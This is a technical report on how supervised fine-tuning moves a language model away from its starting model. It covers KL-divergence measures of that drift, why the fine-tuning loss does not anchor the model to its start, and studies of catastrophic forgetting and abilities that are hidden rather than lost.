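# Drift from the base model in supervised fine-tuning of language models, and the constraints against it

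## What does fine-tuning change in a language model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example texts that it should imitate. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt an existing assistant to a narrow use, such as radiology reports or one firm's customer letters. The training moves the model away from where it started, and the model may lose some of its earlier abilities. This report examines how far the model moves, whether that distance explains the losses, and what could limit the movement.

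### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model computes probabilities. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a character) that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Software generates text by drawing a token from the model's next-token distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. So any change in how the model behaves is a change in these probabilities.

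Pretraining fits language models to a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 for a token with probability 0.9 and 2.30 for a token with probability 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. A language model that has been pretrained on broad text but not yet fine-tuned is called a base model.

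A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The book also shows actual output from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with an executive order, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

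Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Each example is a prompt with a desired reply, and the prompt is usually masked so that only the reply's tokens count toward the loss. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining, with about ten thousand examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3. The steps are also smaller. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

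The replies are also fixed before training begins, whether they come from a person, another model, or an earlier copy of the same model. On-policy data, by contrast, is sampled from the model being trained, at or near its current state. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning the term strictly means samples from the exact current model, but that people who train on preferences often also use it for samples from the checkpoint where training began.

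A hospital could specialise a model through SFT on medical questions and answers, or it could continue pretraining on raw medical text, which has no prompts or replies, and compute the loss on every token. Continued pretraining teaches the model what medical documents contain. Question-answer pairs also teach it how to respond, and the two kinds of training seem to change different parts of the model.

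*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took text written by a tuned model and checked how the untuned model ranked the token at each position. For Llama-2-chat, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its first three. The tokens ranked lower than that were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers. Llama-2-chat went through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement after SFT on reasoning problems made from programming contests. The first choice stayed the same at 78.9% of positions, the new token had ranked second or third at 15.6%, and it had ranked lower at 5.5%. Words typical of contest problems and their solutions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", dominated the last group.

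Continued pretraining on medical text had a different effect in *ADEPT* (2025), where the shifted tokens were concentrated in medical terminology. But ADEPT is a special training method, and the test texts also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Counting ranks is crude because the count stays the same when the top token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99. Each token also conditions all the later ones, so a single different choice early in a reply can completely change the rest.

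The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its output has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, before and after SFT. The absolute changes added up to roughly 0.7% of the weights' total magnitude, yet the model's predictions had changed noticeably across whole responses. Measurements of drift should therefore use the output distribution, which is what matters to a user.

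### KL divergence, in both orders

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average, over outcomes x drawn from p, of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although nearly everyone in the field calls it one.

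Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A, which is wrong, and B and C, which are both right. The starting model assigns A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.1. Every fine-tuning example for this prompt gives answer C, and training continues until the model assigns C a probability of 1.

KL(new||start) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats

KL(start||new) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 1) = ∞

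The first figure averages over the new model's answers. The new model always answers C, which was unusual for the starting model but still came up one time in ten. The second figure averages over the starting model's answers. Nine in ten of those are A or B, which the new model can no longer produce.

Real models give every token some probability, so the infinity is a limiting case, but the asymmetry appears well before the limit. If the new model keeps a probability of 0.01 each on A and B, KL(new||start) is 2.16 nats and KL(start||new) is 3.20. If it keeps 0.0001 on each, the figures are 2.30 and 7.35. The first is now close to its limit, while the second keeps growing as the probabilities shrink. The divergence can become truly infinite when a system discards the least likely tokens before sampling, as many do, because a token can then be possible under one model and impossible under the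 other. For this reason, Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2.

The names of the two orders cause confusion because they depend on which distribution is the target. For a target p and a model q, KL(p||q) is the forward KL and KL(q||p) is the reverse. If the starting model is the target, KL(start||new) is forward and KL(new||start) is reverse. In SFT itself, however, the target is the distribution that the training replies come from. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Retaining by Doing* that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from that distribution to the model. This KL does not involve the starting model. "Forward KL" can therefore mean either quantity, so it is safer to write out the two distributions.

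Length also matters, because the KL divergence between two models over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, where the preceding text comes from the first of the two distributions. Meng and colleagues include a short proof. Even a small drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 400-token answer.

A KL figure is therefore usable only if it comes with the order of the two models, the unit of text and the prompts. For example, *PG-SFT* (2026) reports a KL(start||new) of 0.0732 after ordinary SFT, computed on the assistant's tokens in 120 held-out records of an AI agent doing software tasks. The text before each token came from the dataset, so the figure measures drift on those texts, not on text that either model would have written.

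### Drift, forgetting and overfitting

Fine-tuning can cause drift, catastrophic forgetting and overfitting, which discussions often conflate. Drift is a change in the model's output distribution relative to the starting model, measured on specified prompts. Catastrophic forgetting, or forgetting for short, is the loss of abilities the model had before it trained on something new. Overfitting is fitting the training examples at the expense of performance on unseen examples of the same task.

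Drift can be harmless. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and its developer trains it to answer all questions in full sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The distribution over the first token of a reply changes almost completely, so the KL divergence is large in either direction. But the model still answers as many questions about capitals correctly as before, and it uses the new style on questions outside the training set.

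Forgetting requires very little drift. For example, the right answer to an old exam question might have probability 0.41 and one wrong answer 0.40. If fine-tuning swaps these two probabilities and leaves the rest unchanged, the KL divergence is only about 0.00025 nats, but a model that always outputs its most likely answer now gets the question wrong. A test full of such near-ties would show heavy forgetting after almost no drift. Forgetting is impossible if the distribution is unchanged on every prompt, but researchers measure drift only on particular prompts, and performance may have dropped on others.

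A firm might overfit a model by training it repeatedly on the same 200 letters. The loss on those letters falls towards zero, while the loss on other letters of the same kind falls at first and then rises. The model's scores on general exams and its replies to unrelated prompts may hardly change. In that case, the model has drifted on prompts that ask for such letters, most of all on the prompts for the 200 training letters, and hardly at all on other prompts.

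Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even while performance on unseen examples of the new task improves. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on facts about 200 invented authors. Accuracy on held-out questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by 19.6 points. A developer who tracked only the held-out author questions would have missed this loss, even if they had stopped training at the best score on those questions.

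Researchers define forgetting in more than one way. Chen and colleagues measure it as the average drop in accuracy across tasks the model did not train on. In their theory, Prashant and colleagues define it as a rise in the loss on old tasks. Loss can rise without a drop in accuracy. If the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but a model that outputs its most likely answer still gets it right. Accuracy is closer to what users care about, but loss shows forgetting earlier.

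### The "base" is often not a base model

Lambert notes that a substantial share of fine-tuning today starts not from a base model but from published "Instruct" or "Thinking" models, which have already been through SFT and reinforcement learning. "Starting model" is the neutral term for the checkpoint where a run begins.

Papers use the term "base model" loosely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) refers throughout to divergence from "the base model", but in its language experiments that model is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. The row marked "Base" in the author-facts experiment is Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues also start from instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, but call them initial policies.

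The meaning of a model's distance from its starting point depends on whether the starting model was already instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned model can follow directions and decline dangerous requests, and much of that ability comes from training after pretraining. Further training can erase it, which is why Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets in their tests of forgetting. A run that erased the instruction tuning entirely would count as a large drift from the starting model, even though it had brought the model closer to its pretrained base.

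### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that fine-tuning should change a model's language distribution only as much as the task requires. The reasoning is that the model's general abilities are part of that distribution, so training cannot damage the parts it leaves unchanged.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) gave an early formal version of the idea that fine-tuning should change a model only as much as the task requires. It expresses the task as constraints on averages, such as requiring every text to be about sports and half of them to mention a female character. Many distributions satisfy such constraints, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL(new||start). This generalises the maximum entropy principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who in 1957 proposed choosing the least specific distribution that fits the known facts.

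The three-answer example shows what the rule selects. Let the task be to answer correctly, so that A must drop to zero. Putting everything on C costs 2.30 nats. Putting everything on B costs ln(1 / 0.4), about 0.92. The cheapest solution deletes A and rescales the other two, which gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2:

KL(new||start) = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

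Anything beyond 0.69 nats is movement that the task did not call for. The model trained on C alone has overshot by 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues state the strong form of the hypothesis, writing that to adapt without forgetting, algorithms "should explicitly aim to minimize KL divergence from the base model". They measure it in the other order, as KL(start||new), on prompts from the new task. By that measure all three solutions above are infinitely far from the start, because each gives A zero probability. The measure can therefore only compare models that keep a little probability on the wrong answer, as real models do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on its own outputs, scored by a reward model fitted to human preferences. It commonly adds an explicit penalty on KL(new||start) for other reasons, while plain SFT has no such penalty.

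How much drift the task requires depends on whether the exact wording matters. If C is the wording that a firm insists on for legal reasons, the minimum is 2.30 nats. If C is just how one annotator happened to phrase a correct answer, 1.61 of those nats were unnecessary. The training examples and the loss are the same in both cases.

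## Why does the fine-tuning loss not hold the model near its start?

The SFT loss depends only on the training replies and the probabilities the current model gives them, not on the probabilities the starting model gave.

### The loss measures distance from the data

For a single prompt, let data(y) be the share of training replies that equal y, and model(y) the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is the average of −ln model(y) over the training replies. As Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, it splits into two terms:

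loss = −Σ data(y) ln model(y)

= Σ data(y) ln( data(y) / model(y) ) − Σ data(y) ln data(y)

= KL(data||model) + H(data)

H(data) is the entropy of the replies, which measures how much they vary. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so any change to the weights that lowers the loss lowers KL(data||model) by the same amount. The starting model appears in neither term and only supplies the initial weights.

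In the three-answer example, the starting model gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.5, and the right answers B and C 0.4 and 0.1. If 60% of the annotators wrote B and 40% wrote C, the lowest loss any model can reach is the entropy of their replies, 0.67 nats. The starting model's loss is 1.47. Of the models that give only right answers, the one closest to the starting model gives B 0.8 and C 0.2. Its loss is 0.78, which is 0.10 above the minimum, because it keeps the starting model's four-to-one ratio of B to C. Further training moves that ratio toward the annotators' 60/40 split, and so takes the model further from its start, although both answers are right.

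Most datasets contain only one reply per prompt, which makes the target more concentrated. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each position as a distribution with all its probability on the observed token. According to *ProFit* (2026), training towards this target suppresses every other token, including those that would begin a valid paraphrase.

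The initial weights do have some influence. Many settings of the weights fit a small dataset about equally well, and training ends at one that it can reach from the start in a limited number of small steps, so fine-tuned models often stay fairly close to where they began. But this closeness comes from the size and number of the steps, and nothing in the loss would keep the model close if a developer took larger steps or more of them.

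### Unlikely tokens produce the largest updates

The last layer of a language model gives every token v a score z_v, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w)

Differentiating the loss −ln p_y for a training token y gives a simple gradient on the logits:

gradient on z_v = p_v − 1 if v is the training token, and p_v otherwise

The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, in proportion to its gradient. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the training reply is C. The gradients are then 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, so the step raises C's logit and lowers the other two. B's logit falls almost as much as A's, although B is right. Once the model gives C a probability of 0.99, the gradient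 on C is only −0.01 and learning from this example has nearly stopped.

The size of the push also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over the other tokens. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, measure the push by summing the squared gradients on all the logits, which they call token energy. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. If the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the energy is 0.99. If a single wrong token holds all of it, the energy is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. A training token with probability 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on one other token, has an energy of 0.02.

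The largest updates occur where the model confidently predicts something different from the training text. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these cases "confident conflicts" in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. In their example, the label is "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Such tokens form a visible cluster in SFT data but are largely missing from text that the model samples itself.

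Diao and colleagues tested whether these tokens cause forgetting. They ranked the training tokens by probability and by the entropy of the model's prediction, and removed those in the bottom 15% of both rankings from the loss. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks. They also report that such masking weakens learning of the target task, so part of the benefit may come from learning less.

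Ren and colleagues varied the energy cut-off above which they masked tokens. With a cut-off of 1.5 or 1.8, accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems used for training, changed by at most 2.6 points, and the models retained more of their general abilities. When they lowered the cut-off to 1.0, some models learned almost nothing. Training on the extreme conflicts therefore does damage that the new task doesn't require, but the model needs many of the tokens just below them to learn the task.

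*InfoSFT* (2026) rewrites the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as an average over samples from the model itself. A sample counts only if it matches the training reply, and its weight is then 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that reply. If p is 0.001, the model would produce the reply about once in 1,000 samples, and the weight of 1,000 exactly offsets that rarity. SFT therefore trains at full strength on replies that would hardly ever come up in a method that relies on the model's own samples.

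### With only new data, the best share for old behaviour is zero

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) works out how far training lowers the probability of whatever is absent from the data, using a deliberately simple model. The model produces old behaviour with probability b and new behaviour with probability 1 − b, and all the training data show new behaviour. In the simplest case, no text could be an example of both old and new behaviour.

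Let new(y) be the model's distribution over texts when it produces new behaviour. The model as a whole then gives a training text y the probability (1 − b) × new(y), and the factor 1 − b comes out of the logarithm as a separate term:

KL(data||model) = ln( 1 / (1 − b) ) + KL(data||new)

The term KL(data||new) measures how well the model imitates the new texts. The other term depends only on b:

| Share of old behaviour, b | ln( 1 / (1 − b) ) |
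|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 |

Even a model that imitates the new texts perfectly can lower its loss by giving up old behaviour, no matter how well it performed that behaviour.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the same happens when old and new texts overlap, as long as the two distributions are not identical. The loss rises strictly with b, so its only minimum is at b = 0. If a logit controls b, the gradient on that logit is b − r, where r is the model's average probability that a training text came from the old behaviour. Like the gradient for a token, this is a current probability minus a target. For two bell curves four standard deviations apart and b = 0.5, their bound shows that r is below 0.07, so the gradient is above 0.43, compared with 0.5 if the texts did not overlap.

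The theorem describes where training ends up if it continues forever, and the approach is slow. Without overlap, the gradient equals b, the old share, so it shrinks as b does. Continuous training from b = 0.5 takes about 10 units of time to reach 0.1 and about 103 to reach 0.01, so a short run ends with b well above zero. Including old examples in the data also moves the minimum, and b settles at the fraction of the data they make up.

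The old behaviour can survive fine-tuning intact. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap and use separate parameters, the gradient on the old behaviour's parameters is exactly zero. The model can still produce the old texts as well as before, but it no longer selects them.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call their setting "intentionally minimal", and its most important omission is the prompt. The setting treats the share of old behaviour, b, as a single number, but in a language model that share depends on what the user asks. A model fine-tuned on a firm's letters could produce only the new style when asked for a letter and only its old behaviour when asked a maths question. It would reach the lowest possible loss and forget nothing. The theorem applies directly only where the same prompt could lead to either behaviour, such as a request for a letter that doesn't name the firm.

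The choice of two modes also matters. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the two-mode picture, found that their comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning reversed when they represented the model with a single bell curve instead. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't favour keeping old behaviour, but it doesn't explain why behaviour changes on prompts that never appeared in training.

### How training on one prompt changes the answers to others

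A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an SFT step that changes one answer generally changes others. If the model instead stored its answers in a table with a separate row for each prompt, SFT would change only the rows for prompts in the training data.

The last layer shows how. It computes the logits by multiplying a weight matrix by the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. For one training step on this layer, the change in the logits at some other prompt is:

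change = learning rate × (target − p) × (h_train · h_other)

Here target − p is the push from the training token, and h_train · h_other, the dot product of the two hidden states, measures their similarity. The other prompt receives the same push, scaled by this similarity. If the dot product is 60% of the training prompt's dot product with itself, the push of 0.9 towards C becomes 0.54 at the other prompt, even if C is wrong there.

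Ren and colleagues note that the dot products between hidden states are typically positive, so a token that training makes more likely in one place tends to become more likely elsewhere. The earlier layers also spread influence, including between different tokens that the last layer represents similarly. To a first approximation, the total change in the log-probability of an old answer is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients over all the weights, one for the old answer and one for the new. A negative product means forgetting, but the product can also be positive, which is how fine-tuning on one task can improve another.

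These effects can accumulate without any single large conflict. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the model should answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU with A, B, C or D. Training on GSM8K repeatedly rewards openings such as "To solve this". Each example slightly raises the probability that the model will also start its MMLU answer this way, until it no longer answers with a letter. Masking the high-energy tokens barely affected the total probability of the four letters, so this slower loss cannot be explained by confident conflicts, which Diao and colleagues consider the main cause of forgetting.

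Changing the format of the replies did reduce forgetting. Ren and colleagues first taught a base model to answer MMLU questions in one format, then trained it on GSM8K in either the same format or a different one. With the same format, the model became much worse at following the instructions for MMLU, but with a different format it largely kept this ability and still learned GSM8K. When they swapped the two formats, the pattern reversed. Forgetting thus depended on whether the model processed the old and new prompts similarly, a factor the two-mode theorem leaves out.

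### Forgotten abilities may only be hidden

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a fine-tuned model often misjudges which task it faces. Raghunathan had already worked on a related explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. In that work, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. The same idea gives a formula for any reply:

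P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, task)

The sum runs over the tasks that the prompt could represent. Fine-tuning can damage the model's skill at a task, P(reply | prompt, task), or its inference of which task applies, P(task | prompt). On the implicit-inference account, it damages the inference. P(task | prompt) plays the role of b in the two-mode model, but varies with the prompt. The loss pushes the probabilities of the old tasks towards zero on the training prompts and, because the same weights process every prompt, also lowers them somewhat on other prompts.

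If the account is right, a model should still have abilities it seems to have lost. Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can bring such abilities back, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments have tested the idea in other ways.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts a model had learned. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, and then on questions and answers about the same people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

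To check whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model from various points in the run on half of the original questions, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and was still 96% for the model at the end of the run. Retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so the model must still have stored them. But the recovery required thousands of old examples, so for a user who has only the fine-tuned model, the ability is gone in practice.

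Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked inside the network for signs that the model misjudges the task. They used function vectors, which summarise how a model represents a task. To compute one, they gave the model several examples of a task, identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that most affected the answer, and added up those heads' average outputs. They then fine-tuned chat models such as Llama-2-7b-chat on a series of language tasks.

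In one series, adding an old task's original vector to the fine-tuned model's hidden states raised the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, by an average of 7.3 points. In another case, subtracting the newly trained task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they tried five layers for each intervention and reported the best result, which favours large gains, and the vectors restored only part of the lost performance.

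Another result from Jiang and colleagues is hard to explain if fine-tuning only makes the model misjudge the task. After Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 59.0 to 24.2 with five worked examples in the prompt, but only from 57.9 to 47.4 with none. The examples should have made the task clearer and the drop smaller. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, a better prompt may recover some abilities but is not a reliable fix.

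The pattern of losses across skills also fits the account. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 between how much each skill had improved during post-training and how much it fell after further fine-tuning. Instruction following dropped by roughly 8 to 15 points on one new dataset, while skills that post-training had barely improved, such as those tested by MMLU, hardly changed. The paper takes this as strong evidence that fine-tuning returns a model towards its pretrained behaviour. That would make sense if post-training mostly teaches a model which of its existing abilities to use. But the pattern isn't universal, since MMLU accuracy fell sharply when Prashant and colleagues trained a model on invented authors.

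Palit and colleagues found that knowledge can be both hidden and lost in the same run. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for each group came from separate lists, so the two groups had different possible home towns, for example. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined.

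The collapse happens because training on one prompt also changes the model's outputs for others. Every new answer came from B's list, so the early steps pushed the hidden states for all the facts in the same direction, towards B's answers. The facts about A kept their positions relative to one another, but B's answers now outranked the correct ones. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in A's logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute the recovery to a layer that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift leaves little room for the details of individual facts. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the shift interferes with them and training reverses it.

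They repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, using real facts it could already recall. After training on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Because a car's name suggests a car maker, the common shift kept helping the model predict the new answers, so training did not undo it.

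Removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones. Removing one shared direction doesn't reverse the slow decline, which consists of separate changes to individual facts.

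Misjudging the task may cause lasting damage if training continues. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) shows this with a model made of two linear predictors, one for an old task and one for a new task, and a gate that decides how much weight each receives. If the gate gives the old predictor a share e of the weight on new-task inputs, the old predictor's gradient is e / (1 − e) times as large as the new one's. That is about 5% for a share of 0.05 and 43% for a share of 0.3. With the larger share, training on the new task substantially rewrites the weights that the old task needs.

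Wu and colleagues argue that post-training increases this share because it makes a model more likely to treat new inputs as belonging to the tasks it was recently trained on. In their experiments with Qwen3 models, fine-tuning concentrated more of the change in the model's most sensitive weights when it started from the post-trained model than when it started from the corresponding base model. This agrees with the prediction, but they did not directly measure which task the models inferred.

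## How much general ability does narrow training cost?

The measured loss of general ability from narrow training ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of some skills. This range is due partly to differences in the training data and partly to how researchers test the models. A model may fail a test of an ability it still has, and its average score can stay steady even when many of its individual answers change.

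### Counting answers lost and gained

Most studies compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark before and after training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object that this treats facts as interchangeable, when learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They ask a model the same questions before and after training, and count the answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is only the difference between these counts, so a 5-point fall could mean that 5% of answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 20% went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right.

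Guessing also makes answers change. On a test with four options, two models that know nothing and guess independently would each score 25%, and about 19% of the questions (0.25 × 0.75) would look forgotten. Harmon and colleagues therefore assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. A model with accuracy a then gets a share (1 − a) / (k − 1) of the questions right by luck, which leaves:

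known = a − (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The share of questions that should go from right to wrong through luck alone is:

chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The paper subtracts the estimated losses due to luck from the observed losses. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the answers go from right to wrong. Luck accounts for 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, so the corrected loss is 8%. The paper prints "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match its formula. The correction for gains is the same product, so both counts fall by the same amount.

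This correction is rough. A model that favours option C will often make the same lucky guess twice, so luck changes fewer answers than the formula assumes and the correction removes too much. The researchers also sampled the answers with some randomness, which causes an error in the other direction. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time would go from right to wrong in 24% of pairs of runs, even without training. This noise seems small, at least for strong models. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, apparently barely changed in its last round of training, and it went from right to wrong on 1.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 1.4%.

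### Training on raw domain text

Continued pretraining on raw text from one field can improve a model's performance on tasks in that field. Gururangan and colleagues argued for it in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), when developers typically fine-tuned a separate model for each task and general abilities mattered less. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Reading Comprehension* (2023), Cheng and colleagues reported that training on raw domain text taught their models about the domain but badly hurt their ability to answer questions when prompted.

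Harmon and colleagues measured the effect on newer models by comparing Qwen2.5 base models with Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain those models on large collections of code and mathematical text. They drew the tests from 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because all the models were base models and were given the same kind of prompt, with a few worked examples.

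The 7B base model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, after the correction for guessing. The code version lost correct answers on 7.6% of all the questions and gained them on 6.2%, while the maths version lost them on 12.9% and gained them on 6.3%. The code version therefore lost about one in eight of the base model's correct answers, and the maths version about one in five.

Maths training did the most damage in subjects far from maths. On questions about history, law, geography and similar subjects, the maths model lost 20.0% and gained 1.6%, while the code model lost 7.0% and gained 2.2%. The maths model lost more than it gained even on maths questions, 7.5% against 4.3%. Many of the maths questions came from MMLU, where the base models had to answer without writing out any working. That may have hidden much of what the model had learned.

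Harmon and colleagues report that larger models forget slightly less. Among the code models, the loss as a share of initial ability falls steadily from 13% for the smallest (3B) to 9% for the largest (32B). The raw losses, in the same order, show little trend (6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%) because the larger models had more ability to begin with.

How the researchers asked the questions mattered at least as much. The code models appeared to forget much more when they were given a chat-style prompt without worked examples. The models often followed an answer with code, or put the answer inside the code, where the scoring program could not find it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of this apparent loss. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on raw text weakens a model's habit of answering questions more than it weakens the knowledge behind the answers.

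These figures may understate the risk for a hospital or law firm that tries similar narrow training. A large developer considered Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math good enough to release, and developers rarely publish the runs that went badly.

### Training on questions and answers

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement for SFT in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained models on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. Training used 100,000 examples and three passes over the data. The table gives average accuracy before the first task and after the last.

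| Starting model | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca-7B (LLaMA-7B after general instruction tuning) | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B (instruction-tuned) | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so two of the three models ended up doing no better than chance. This floor also explains the study's best-known finding, that larger models forget more. The average relative loss on MMLU rose from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.4% for the largest, but the smallest had started at 27.2%, barely above chance, and had little room to fall. All four sizes finished between 23.8% and 25.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have lost more because they started with higher scores.

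Forgetting can also look like an improvement. On a test of social bias, the share of cases in which BLOOMZ-7.1B preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, but a model with no language ability would score about 50% by chance, so some of the drop could be due to forgetting.

Much smaller datasets can do comparable damage to newer models. In the experiment on invented authors, Prashant and colleagues trained on 90% of 4,000 question-answer pairs for up to five passes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 19.6 points on MMLU, 9.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and 7.3 on HellaSwag and 2.0 on WinoGrande, which both test common sense. It also lost 13.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

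Llama-3-8B learned the authors equally well, going from 52.8% to 83.3%, but lost different abilities. It dropped 21.7 points on IFEval and only 3.6 on MMLU. (The paper doesn't label this model as instruction-tuned, but it probably was, because another method lowered its IFEval score by 50 points, and a base model would be unlikely to score that high to begin with.) The average loss over the four general tests was almost the same for both models, 9.6 points for Qwen and 9.0 for Llama, so a developer who saw only the averages would not know that Qwen had become worse at exam questions and Llama at following instructions.

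The dataset about invented authors was not unusually harmful. Prashant and colleagues also trained both models on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, and the average drop in general ability over all six runs was about 10 points. Smaller learning rates prevented much of the drop, but the models then learned less of the new material.

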